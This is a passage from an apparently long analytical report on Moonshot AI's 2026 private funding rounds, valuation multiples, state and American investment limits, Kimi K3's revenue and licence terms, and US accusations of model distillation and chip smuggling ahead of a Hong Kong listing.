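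### DeepSeek's terms as a comparison

The National AI fund, a state investor, got voting rights and no lock-up in DeepSeek's June round. The commercial investors got no votes and had to agree not to sell for five years. Gordon lists the battery maker CATL among them. DeepSeek reportedly hopes to list as early as the second quarter of 2027. If it does, and if the five years began when the round closed, the commercial investors would have to hold their shares until mid-2031, about four years after public trading began.

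Those terms gave the state a privileged position but not control. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The company was worth about 400 billion yuan after the round, so the other investors' 30 billion bought about 7.5%, and the state fund had only part of that. Taking votes away from the commercial investors mainly protected Liang, who already owned most of the company. The Information called the deal structure "unusual", so other Chinese AI companies may not use it.

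No report describes anything similar at Moonshot, for either round. Moonshot had some power to impose tough conditions in July, when investors were offering more money than it had originally sought. *月之暗面Kimi完成35亿美元F轮融资 Pre IPO轮已提前开启* (李, 2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, says the round closed early because it had exceeded its target more than threefold. This could mean investors offered much more than Moonshot accepted, or it could just compare the $3.5 billion raised with the $1 billion at the bottom of the original target range.

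But Moonshot was in a weaker position than DeepSeek to set terms for its investors. Liang also owns a hedge fund that could pay for DeepSeek's research, so he could turn away investors who disliked his terms. Yang Zhilin is not known to have that kind of money, and Moonshot had raised capital several times in a year. Investors in the second round would also have been hard to persuade to accept a five-year lock-up, because they reportedly expected to trade their shares more easily after a listing. The National AI fund may have asked Moonshot for the same votes and freedom to sell that it got at DeepSeek. If Moonshot's other investors had those rights too, granting them to the fund would not have been an exception.

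### Limits on American money

On 24 April 2026, three months before the first round closed, Bloomberg reported that China had begun to restrict American investment in its leading technology companies (Bloomberg Law, *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal*, 2026). It said the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had told several private companies to refuse US capital in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval. One person familiar with the matter said Moonshot was among them. Bloomberg described the policy as part of Beijing's response to Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up.

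The report is credible but has no independent confirmation. Reuters attributed the story to Bloomberg and said it could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no Chinese official had confirmed it. Reuters later corrected a detail about TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Regulators had "decided on" restrictions for the company but had not necessarily told it about them. The correction did not affect the statement about Moonshot.

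The guidance reportedly required permission for American investment rather than banning it outright. No report says whether any American investor sought approval for Moonshot's July or August rounds. The overseas institution that asked about shares in August may not have been American. It is also unclear how regulators would treat a Chinese venture fund that had raised some of its money from American pension funds or universities, a common way for foreign capital to reach start-ups.

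Park combines this guidance with American rules and concludes that each country's capital is now "formally excluded" from the other's leading AI companies. That is too strong, because the US Treasury rules that have restricted some American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025 included an exception for publicly traded shares. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, argues instead that US export controls stopped chips but not capital. Her evidence is that Western banks are involved in Moonshot's planned listing. China Money Network names Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. But these banks earn fees for selling shares to others, so their involvement doesn't show that any American money went into the private rounds.

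### Was Beijing taking control?

Park argues that the state was consolidating China's leading AI companies by investing in Moonshot and DeepSeek, and cites their combined valuation of about $85 billion. That figure covers all of the two companies' shares, most of which the state did not own. The National AI fund's entire capital would buy only about a tenth of the two companies at those prices.

Cheng argues more carefully in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, that China's "national team" of state investors was "consolidating around a select group of domestic AI champions". The shareholder lists support Cheng's claim that state investors were concentrating their money on a few companies, but Cheng does not say that the investors were running those companies. Wang told Cheng that such investments went "far beyond commercial returns" and served China's technological self-sufficiency. State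 investors can pursue that goal by supplying money and computing power to a company whose managers remain in charge.

The size of the stakes is also evidence against a takeover through share purchases. Moonshot sold about 10% of the company in May and another 10% in July. Meituan led the May round, and the state fund was reportedly one of several lead investors in July. Even if state investors had bought every share in both rounds, they would have ended up with 19% after dilution. Adding the 6% held indirectly through IDG's fund would still leave the state far from a majority.

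The state investors' timing looks more like that of investors joining a popular deal. The known direct state investors appeared in May, when Moonshot was already worth $20 billion, and in July, after its valuation had risen again. A government that wanted control could have bought a much larger stake for the same money in December. It might not have realised then how important Moonshot would become, but in that case it was still following the market rather than carrying out a long-standing plan. Moonshot also did not obviously need state money to complete the July round, which raised $1.5 billion more than the top of its target range.

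Special rights could change this assessment, since a veto or a board seat can matter far more than a 2% stake. DeepSeek's terms show that the National AI fund can get better treatment than commercial investors, so it might have special rights at Moonshot too. Without any report of such rights, the evidence better fits the simpler explanation that state funds wanted a share in a successful company that also served government policy, and bought one alongside many private investors.

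Beijing had considerable power over Moonshot whether or not it owned shares, because it regulates the company. If Bloomberg's April report is right, China's planning agency could decide whether Americans were allowed to buy Moonshot's shares.

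## How fast the valuation rose

Moonshot's December 2025 investors invested at a valuation of $4.3 billion. By the end of July 2026, the company was valued at $35 billion, about eight times as much, and was seeking new investment at $50 billion. The December investors' shares rose less than eightfold because Moonshot issued new shares in each later round.

### The rounds from December to August

The rounds between December and May are poorly documented. TechNode reported the $4.3 billion valuation without saying whether it included the $500 million raised in December. In January, SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot AI to close on another massive funding round* (2026) cited a CNBC report that another round would soon close at $4.8 billion. If the earlier figure excluded the $500 million, the company was already worth $4.8 billion after the December round, and the January valuation was not an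 increase.

By February, Moonshot's reported valuation had doubled since December. CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* described a round of more than $700 million, led by Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital, as nearly closed. It gave the valuation as above $10 billion but also as double December's, which would be only $8.6 billion. Another round, at a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion, had already begun.

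These reports probably describe two rounds rather than three. CnTechPost counted $1.2 billion across Moonshot's two latest rounds, which equals December's $500 million plus the $700 million, with nothing left over for a separate deal in January. The round letters also suggest this. December's round was Series C, a Chinese business daily called July's the F round, and TechNode called August's the G round. That leaves only D and E for January to May, so the $10 billion to $12 billion offer most likely became the May round, at a much higher price.

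SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) reported the deal on 7 May, but the round took several more weeks to close. On 30 June, 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* reported that it had only recently closed and that the next round had started at a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion.

That was 17 days before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot was already quoting the July price before the public could try the model, so K3's reception cannot explain the rise from $20 billion to $31.5 billion. Expectations for K3 might explain it, since Yang Zhilin had told staff in December that the model was on its way.

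| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (C) | $500 million | $4.3 billion | Not stated | Closed |
| January–February 2026 (probably D) | Over $700 million | $4.8 billion reported in January, about $10 billion in February | Not stated | Nearly closed in February |
| Next round, as planned in February | Not reported | $10 billion to $12 billion | Not stated | Target |
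| May 2026 (probably E) | $2 billion | $20 billion | Post-money | Closed by 30 June |
| July 2026 (F) | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Post-money ($31.5 billion pre-money) | Closed |
| From August 2026 (G) | Not reported | $50 billion | Pre-money | Target; reported as reached by 7 October |

### What a December investor gained

In June headlines, TechNode called the rise a "sixfold increase", while Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, called it sevenfold. Both were describing the same move, from $4.3 billion to the $30 billion Moonshot was then seeking. The new valuation would be about seven times the old one, an increase of about six times the original value. July's $35 billion is 8.1 times the original $4.3 billion.

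These multiples include the money that new investors put in. The gain on a single share is the step-up, which is a round's pre-money valuation divided by the previous round's post-money valuation.

The step-up from May to July was 31.5 ÷ 20, or 1.58, so a share bought in May had gained 58% by July, although the company's valuation had risen by 75%. The step-up from July to the second round was 50 ÷ 35, or 1.43, if investors paid the full price Moonshot asked. The two step-ups multiply to 2.25, so a May investor would have more than doubled their money on paper in about three months.

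Measuring the rise from December takes some guesswork, because nobody stated whether the two earliest valuations were pre-money or post-money. The assumptions here are that December's $4.3 billion and February's $10 billion were both post-money, and that the February round raised exactly $700 million.

| Period | Calculation | Step-up |
|---|---|---|
| December to February | 9.3 ÷ 4.3 | 2.16 |
| February to May | 18 ÷ 10 | 1.80 |
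| May to July | 31.5 ÷ 20 | 1.58 |
| December to July | All three multiplied | 6.1 |

On these assumptions, a share bought in December was worth about six times its purchase price by July. If one or both of the early figures are pre-money, the multiple is between 5.5 and 6.2. If the February round closed at the $4.8 billion reported in January, the multiple falls to about 5.6, because Moonshot would have sold a larger stake for the same $700 million. At the second round's asking price, the main estimate rises to 8.8, compared with a headline multiple of 11.6.

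Moonshot's valuation rose by $30.7 billion between December and July, and about a fifth of the increase was the $6.2 billion in new cash from the three rounds held in those months. On the same assumptions, people who already held shares in December gained $22.1 billion, and those who bought in February and May gained the remaining $2.4 billion. Moonshot had presumably spent some of the $6.2 billion on computing and salaries by July.

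Issuing shares to employees could reduce the gain further. CnTechPost reported that Moonshot planned to use part of the February money to improve staff incentives. If that meant issuing more shares or options, existing shareholders gave up part of the company without Moonshot raising any cash, and their gain was below six times. Moonshot has not published the numbers needed to calculate this.

### The letter of 31 December

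Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026) described an internal letter, dated 31 December 2025, in which Yang said the company was in no rush to go public. The company had just closed its heavily oversubscribed December round and held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash.

The position was reasonable at the time. Moonshot had raised $500 million privately, and its two closest rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), were about to raise only slightly more by going public. A listing would have brought Moonshot public scrutiny without much extra money.

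Less than seven months later, Moonshot sent its investors a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* said the listing could happen within half a year. By early September the company had filed confidentially, according to The Information. The January letter's "no rush" had not ruled out a listing in 2026, but investors who read it then would hardly have expected an application eight months later.

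One possible reason for the change is that a listing had proved more useful than the January proceeds suggested. Listed companies can return to the market for more money, and both rivals did so in July. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, reported that Z.ai was seeking HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), seven times what it had raised in its IPO. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, reported that MiniMax was raising HK$16 billion through new shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

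Moonshot's three private rounds from January to July raised $6.2 billion, compared with about $4.6 billion for Z.ai, including all the money Z.ai sought in July, and $2.7 billion for MiniMax. A shortage of private money therefore doesn't explain Moonshot's change of plan. According to the July report, Moonshot judged the time right once its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June. The high valuations of its listed rivals that month probably also helped.

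### How the rivals' valuations moved

Z.ai began trading on 8 January and MiniMax on 9 January. MiniMax's shares closed 109% up on their first day, giving the company a market value of more than HK$100 billion, according to *跻身“万亿俱乐部* (可 and 陈, 2026). (The US dollar figures below use a rate of HK$7.8 to the dollar.) By 19 January MiniMax was worth about $15.2 billion and Z.ai about $13 billion. In February they were worth $34 billion and $29 billion, so both had roughly doubled in value in a month and were still close together.

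The two companies' market values then diverged. By 5 June MiniMax had fallen below HK$200 billion, less than half its peak, while Z.ai stood just under HK$600 billion (鞭牛士, *双双大跌！智谱市值跌破6000亿港元、MiniMax跌破2000亿港元*, 2026). Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, in the middle of the month, and on 22 June its market value passed HK$1 trillion (Feng, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, 2026). It closed that day at HK$1.07 trillion, or $137 billion, more than five times MiniMax's value.

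Z.ai did not keep that price. The Next Web's *Moonshot is chasing a $50bn valuation, and it wants two funding rounds* (2026) reported on 22 July that Z.ai's shares had lost more than 40% in a month. At the beginning of September the company was worth $66 billion, according to China Money Network. Its share price has swung widely since then, so $66 billion is only a rough guide to its present value. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), for example, reported a 20% rise on the morning of 4 December.

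MiniMax has done far worse. Its shares traded at HK$175.2 at midday on 7 December, according to *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊, 2026), making the company worth about HK$61.8 billion, or $7.9 billion. The shares had traded at HK$616.5 on 22 June. Even the December price followed three days of sharp gains around the release of its M4 model, including a jump of as much as 48% on 4 December, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). MiniMax is now worth well under its value at the end of its first day of trading, and less than a sixth of the valuation Moonshot sought in August.

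DeepSeek, the other obvious comparison, is still private. In May it was discussing its first outside investment at a $45 billion valuation. In June it raised $7.4 billion, which valued it at 400 billion yuan (about $59 billion) including the new money. Gordon reported in July that it was seeking more money at a valuation of up to $71 billion, and China Money Network put its valuation at around $74 billion in September.

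Like Moonshot, DeepSeek was going back to investors within weeks at a higher price, but its increase was smaller. If the $71 billion was pre-money, the step-up was 1.2, compared with Moonshot's 1.43. If it included the new cash, the step-up was even smaller.

### Did the rivals' share prices pull Moonshot's up?

Investors in a company that may soon list want to know what the public would pay for its shares, and the easiest guide is the share price of a similar company. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax had a share price in December, but three weeks later both were listed and each was worth about three times as much as Moonshot, so an investor could reasonably have thought Moonshot was cheap.

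The figures for the first half of the year fit this explanation surprisingly well. The table compares Moonshot's reported valuations, both agreed and sought, with its rivals' market values at about the same time. It mixes pre-money and post-money figures, but the differences are too small to affect the pattern.

| Date in 2026 | Moonshot | Z.ai | MiniMax | Moonshot as a share of Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
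| 19 January | $4.8 billion | $13 billion | $15.2 billion | 37% |
| February | $10 billion | $29 billion | $34 billion | 34% |
| 5–8 June | $30 billion | $77 billion | $26 billion | 39% |
| 22–30 June | $31.5 billion | $137 billion | $25 billion | 23% |
| Early September | $50 billion | $66 billion | Not reported | 76% |

From January to early June, both Moonshot and Z.ai became about six times as valuable, and Moonshot stayed between 34% and 39% of Z.ai's value. The February doubling is particularly hard to explain without the listings. Moonshot's paying users had been growing very quickly, but Yang had already reported that growth in his December letter, so the $4.3 billion valuation should have reflected it. Moonshot had also released a popular new model, K2.5, by February, which may explain some of the increase.

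Three matching ratios could still be a coincidence, or both companies could have been rising for the same reason. Jiang wrote in June that enthusiasm for Chinese AI had raised the valuations of Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. If so, the listed shares reflected that enthusiasm but didn't cause it. DeepSeek's rising price fits either explanation equally well.

MiniMax is a more serious problem for the argument that public share prices pulled Moonshot's valuation up. Between February and early June, MiniMax's value fell by about a quarter while Moonshot's tripled. The argument therefore works only if private investors compared Moonshot with Z.ai and ignored MiniMax. There is a decent case that they did, since Z.ai and Moonshot both compete mainly on general-purpose models for programming and other long tasks, while MiniMax is better known for video and consumer apps. But it is easy to choose Z.ai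 as the right comparison after seeing its share price rise.

Z.ai's rise also did not carry over fully to Moonshot, whose asking price went up by only 5% in June while Z.ai's value rose by almost 80% in 17 days. Moonshot may have set its price too early to benefit, but there were also good reasons to doubt Z.ai's valuation. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether the rally came from better technology or from a shortage of tradable shares. Pan Helin, an economist quoted by 可 and 陈, pointed to that shortage and to expected buying from mainland China after Z.ai joined a major Hong Kong index.

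The shortage of tradable shares was about to ease because cornerstone investors, who are promised shares in an IPO if they agree to hold them for a while, would be free to sell in July. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, valued the shares about to become tradable in this wave of lock-up expiries at $11.5 billion. A private buyer who could not sell Moonshot shares for months had little reason to rely on a price from such a thin market.

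After June, Moonshot's valuation stopped tracking Z.ai's. Z.ai lost about half its value between 22 June and early September, while Moonshot's price rose from $31.5 billion to $50 billion. At 37% of Z.ai's September value, Moonshot would have been worth about $24 billion, less than half of what it was asking. K3 probably pushed the two prices in opposite directions, because a stronger Kimi was bad news for Z.ai, which sells competing models and whose shares had dropped sharply after K3's release.

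Rivals' share prices therefore probably explain a good part of Moonshot's rise up to June, especially in February, but very little of the increase from $35 billion to $50 billion. The explanation for the earlier rise would be weaker if documents from the February or May rounds showed that investors had based their price on Moonshot's own sales forecasts. The IPO will test the $50 billion price. Since MiniMax's collapse, the comparison with rivals is much less favorable to Moonshot than it was in the summer. If public investors still value Moonshot at more than $50 billion, its value depends far less on its rivals' than the early 2026 figures suggest.

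## The revenue and the model behind the price

Moonshot's own sales explain its valuation at least as well as its rivals' share prices do. Its reported annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million in early March 2026 to $1 billion in August, and most of that increase came after the release of Kimi K3.

### Recurring revenue from March to August

The earliest figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet. They said Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, a month after the company released its K2.5 model, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers were offering to commit tens of millions of dollars in spending to get priority on Moonshot's machines.

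Moonshot's financial adviser put ARR at more than $200 million in a statement that Fortune (2026) cited, and Dina dated the figure to April. This figure has a better source than the previous one because an adviser has normally seen the company's accounts, though it also earns a fee for selling the shares.

Moonshot's ARR had passed $300 million by mid-June, according to a source at an institution close to the company cited by 李 (2026) in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*. The source said Moonshot had disclosed the figure in talks with investors. API sales made up more than 70% of revenue, a share also reported in DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said in a speech that API revenue had grown 400%. 李 gives no starting date for that growth, so it can't be checked against the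 ARR figures.

The August figure comes from people familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that Moonshot had told investors its ARR had passed $1 billion. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's story in Chinese on 12 September. Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. Because it was trying to sell shares at a $50 billion valuation, it had a strong incentive to show its best month. But inventing a number would have been reckless, because the accounts in its listing application would expose it.

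| Date in 2026 | Reported ARR | Origin of the figure | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Over $100 million | Unnamed people | CnTechPost |
| April | Over $200 million | Moonshot's financial adviser | Fortune |
| Mid-June | Over $300 million | Moonshot, in talks with investors | 李 |
| August | Over $1 billion | Moonshot, to investors | 杨 |
| End of December | $2 billion | Company target | 杨 |

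*China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* reports that daily sales rose sixfold after K3's launch, which is hard to reconcile with these ARR figures. Six times June's rate would be an ARR of $1.8 billion, but the August figure was only a little over three times June's. The initial surge in customers may have faded, or many new subscribers may have paid for a year in advance, which would raise one day's receipts far more than a month's revenue.

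Moonshot's ARR is also much higher than its sales so far. If revenue in May and July was halfway between that of the months before and after, the company sold about $210 million from March to August, roughly a fifth of its August ARR. Even if ARR rises steadily to $2 billion by December, sales from March to the end of the year will be about $750 million. The prospectus may therefore show less than $1 billion in sales for the year.

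### What the multiples show

Investors often value a young company by comparing its price with its ARR, since it has no profits to compare with.

| Price | Valuation | ARR used | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| May round | $20 billion | $200 million (April) | 100 |
| July round | $31.5 billion | $300 million (June) | 105 |
| Second round, on June revenue | $50 billion | $300 million (June) | 167 |
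| Second round, on August revenue | $50 billion | $1 billion (August) | 50 |

(May's valuation includes the new cash and the others don't. Without the cash, May's multiple is 90.)

The May and July multiples are nearly the same. February's round fits too, because its valuation of about $10 billion was roughly 100 times the ARR that Moonshot reached a few weeks later. Across the three rounds, the valuation rose about as fast as revenue, which weakens the argument that Z.ai's shares raised Moonshot's valuation in the spring. Few businesses sell for a multiple near 100, though, and rivals' share prices may still explain why investors accepted one.

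The second round looks either very expensive or fairly cheap, depending on which month's ARR is used. When the $50 billion figure came out in July, the latest published ARR was June's, which put the valuation at 167 times ARR. Someone who believed that sales had risen sixfold could have calculated a multiple of 28. Investors who paid in late August or later probably knew about the $1 billion ARR, which makes the multiple 50. If Moonshot meets its year-end target, the same price will be 25 times ARR.

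Second-round investors paid half the multiple of August revenue that May's investors had paid of April revenue. The July investors did best, because their $31.5 billion valuation was 105 times ARR when Moonshot set the price but less than 32 times ARR by the end of August.

These multiples deserve little weight. Most of the revenue behind them comes from API customers, whose spending recurs only if they keep using Kimi, and ARR leaves out costs. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026), which also gave a multiple of 100, listed what public investors would want to examine instead, including recognised revenue, gross margins, customer retention and infrastructure spending. Moonshot has not published these figures.

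### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. That is almost four times as many as recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, by Sacra's figures. Moonshot released K3 through its own services on 17 July (16 July in the United States) and published the weights on 27 July. The model can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels or a large body of code.

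K3 contains 896 sub-networks called experts but uses only 16 of them for any one token, so it needs far less calculation than its size suggests. All the experts must still be held in memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

At launch K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That put it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (China Daily, 2026). By late October its score was 44, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). A published model doesn't get worse, so Artificial Analysis had presumably made the tests harder or changed how it combined them. The two scores aren't comparable, but K3's rank had dropped as newer models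 came out.

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3. Fortune reported prices of $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 and $50 for Fable. K2.6, an earlier Kimi model, reportedly cost about $4. If so, part of the jump in sales came from the higher price. Customers who moved from K2.6 to K3 and used the same number of output tokens would have paid almost four times as much for them, and a sixfold rise in output revenue would have required only about 60% more tokens.

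Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because it lacked computing capacity, but sales had resumed by the time KrASIA's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3* appeared. Turning away subscribers before API customers made commercial sense because a subscriber pays a fixed fee and may use the model heavily, whereas an API customer pays for every token. The API was also already the larger business.

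### Charging for a model that others can run

Moonshot can still sell API access and subscriptions after giving away K3's weights, largely because the model is so big. Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run it on their own equipment (*China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*).

Larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI under the "Model as a Service" clause of the licence published with the weights. The clause's $20 million revenue threshold includes all sales by a company and its affiliates, so Microsoft would exceed it even if it sold no K3 tokens. The clause also covers modified versions, so a host can't avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming K3.

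The licence defines "Model as a Service" fairly narrowly, as giving outsiders access to the model in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, parameters or training data. A software company that builds K3 into a feature of its own product doesn't need an agreement, and neither does a service that only relays requests to someone else's machines. Companies can also use K3 internally for free. The programming tool Cursor, which used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, would probably owe Moonshot nothing for doing the same with K3.

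A separate clause requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Customers who get the model from Moonshot or a certified partner are exempt from both rules, which gives companies a small reason to buy there.

The licence sets no fee. People familiar with the talks told Reuters in August that Moonshot was seeking "up to 30%" from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and that the discussions were at an early stage. The parties had not yet agreed how to split the revenue, who could see customers' data or how to audit token usage. Without audits, Moonshot would have to trust each host's count of its own sales.

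At K3's list price, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 per million output tokens. Moonshot would earn less per token than on its own API, but the host would pay for the chips and electricity. Licensing could therefore be very profitable, and it would let Moonshot sell more K3 usage than its own machines can handle. But hosts would have to sell $333 million worth of K3 a year for Moonshot to earn $100 million, a tenth of its August ARR.

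Smaller companies have already signed. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud provider, confirmed a commercial agreement, and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing deal, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Neither revealed the percentage. The newsletter also reported that Alibaba was preparing a similar licence for its next Qwen model. Fees on other leading open models would help Moonshot by giving hosts less reason to avoid K3.

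### Free weights, new rivals and scarce chips

The most common objection to the price is that nobody can charge much for a model that competitors can download. Dina made a similar objection in July, noting that open-weight AI loses money. A host that didn't pay to train K3 only has to cover the cost of running it, so it can charge less than Moonshot.

There was little sign of this at first. When the weights came out, seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were already offering K3, and Willison (2026) noted that most charged the same as Moonshot. The licence probably helped keep prices up, since a host that must hand over part of its revenue has less room to cut them, and so did the cost of running such a large model.

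Moonshot still cut its price by a third when it released an improved version of K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The new model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so Moonshot has to sell 50% more tokens to earn the same revenue. DeepSeek and Xiaomi were still cheaper, according to Franzen, so Moonshot more likely cut its price to compete with other models than because hosts were undercutting it with its own model. Using its machines more efficiently could also have helped it afford the cut.

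K3 also soon lost its lead over other open models, which is awkward for investors who bought in at a $50 billion valuation largely on the strength of K3. The best evidence in their favor is its successor, K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the revised Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-step work on a computer's command line, it scored 67%, up from K3's 13%. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was much smaller, from 47% to 52%.

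K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot can regain a lead. This supports the valuation better than K3 alone, which might have been a lucky success. It also means that the company has to keep regaining its lead, and each new model costs money to train before it earns anything.

The chip shortage limits both training and sales. Moonshot was already rationing API capacity in March, after K2.5, months before the July halt. It clearly has demand if it is turning customers away, and $3.5 billion buys a lot of computing. But American export controls restrict which advanced chips Moonshot can legally get, however much cash it has. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that the company is looking for more of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which are central to one of the American accusations against it.

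### The distillation and chip accusations

On 22 July, a day after Bloomberg reported the double raise, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 with stolen technology. He wrote on X that the company had run a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models, Quartz (2026) reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Blackwell chips in Thailand.

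The administration threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. The Commerce Department was formally investigating how Chinese AI companies got advanced American chips. But an official told Schwartz that talks about adding Moonshot to the department's entity list, which restricts exports to named companies, were only preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

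Moonshot answered only part of this. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's performance gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, Reuters reported, but that leaves open whether Moonshot also trained the model on Fable's outputs. The company did not respond to Bloomberg about the chips. China's commerce ministry publicly answered a question about the American threats, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, but the government's reply does not replace an answer from Moonshot.

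In September, Anthropic itself accused Moonshot of unauthorised distillation, according to Sacra. In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) named Moonshot's model as K3.1 Pro, but it relayed the same story, attributed to people with direct knowledge of the matter, without confirming it separately. Sacra found no public response from Moonshot to either allegation.

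The October story is plausible on timing. OpenAI released Astra in early September, seven weeks before K3.1 Pro came out. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, which takes much less time than building a model of this size from scratch, and a stronger model's outputs are especially useful at that stage. The big improvement in multi-step computer tasks also fits the story, since Moonshot could have trained K3 on records of Astra completing such tasks. But Moonshot could have got similar gains by training K3 on its own attempts at the tasks, and copying Astra doesn't easily explain how K3.1 Pro scored above Astra on the Intelligence Index.

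The July accusations evidently did not deter investors. The first round closed within a week of Kratsios's post, although many investors may have committed before it. A Chinese investor could reasonably have discounted an American official's charge against a successful Chinese competitor.

Even so, the accusations bear on the price. If Moonshot depends on American models for part of its progress, their makers can slow it down by detecting and blocking its accounts. Moonshot has also earned more revenue abroad than in China since February. The entity list restricts what Americans can export to a company, so being on it would not in itself stop them from buying access to Kimi. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google would probably be reluctant to sign revenue-sharing deals with a listed company. According to the blog Interconnected, such deals also expose Moonshot to American law.

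### Undisclosed losses

Moonshot's accounts are not public because it filed its listing application confidentially, as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also reported. They probably show a loss. TMTPost's *China’s MiniMax Poised for One of World’s Fastest AI IPOs* (2025) cites MiniMax's prospectus, which reported a loss of $465 million in 2024 on revenue of $30.5 million. Some of that loss may be non-cash accounting charges. Moonshot now has far more revenue than MiniMax had then, but it also trains one of the largest models in the world.

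The valuation could be right despite Moonshot's losses. The company held about $1.4 billion at the end of 2025 and raised another $6.2 billion by July, so it is unlikely to run out of money soon. Investors in the two rounds were paying for what it might earn in several years, and spending heavily on models and computing now could be the right way to reach those earnings.

Whether $50 billion was a sensible price depends on how much Moonshot can eventually sell and how much of that it keeps. If its growth slows and public investors value it at ten times annual sales, which would still be generous, it would need sales of $5 billion a year, five times its August rate, to be worth $50 billion. To reach that entirely through its API at K3.1 Pro's prices, it would have to process about seven and a half times as many tokens as in August. That is quite conceivable after tenfold growth between March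 and August.

The margin is the harder part. Investors who pay ten times sales usually expect a company to keep most of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, as software companies do. A good software company keeps 70 cents of each dollar. If Moonshot keeps 35, it would need $10 billion in sales to earn the same gross profit as a software company with $5 billion. A low margin is a real possibility, given Moonshot's price cuts and the cost of running K3.

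## The corporate restructuring and the Hong Kong listing

Investors in both rounds were counting on a Hong Kong listing to cash out. In the spring of 2026, Moonshot could not be confident of getting one because most of its early investors held shares in a company registered in the Cayman Islands, and Chinese regulators had become reluctant to let such companies list.

### How a Cayman company came to hold a Beijing business

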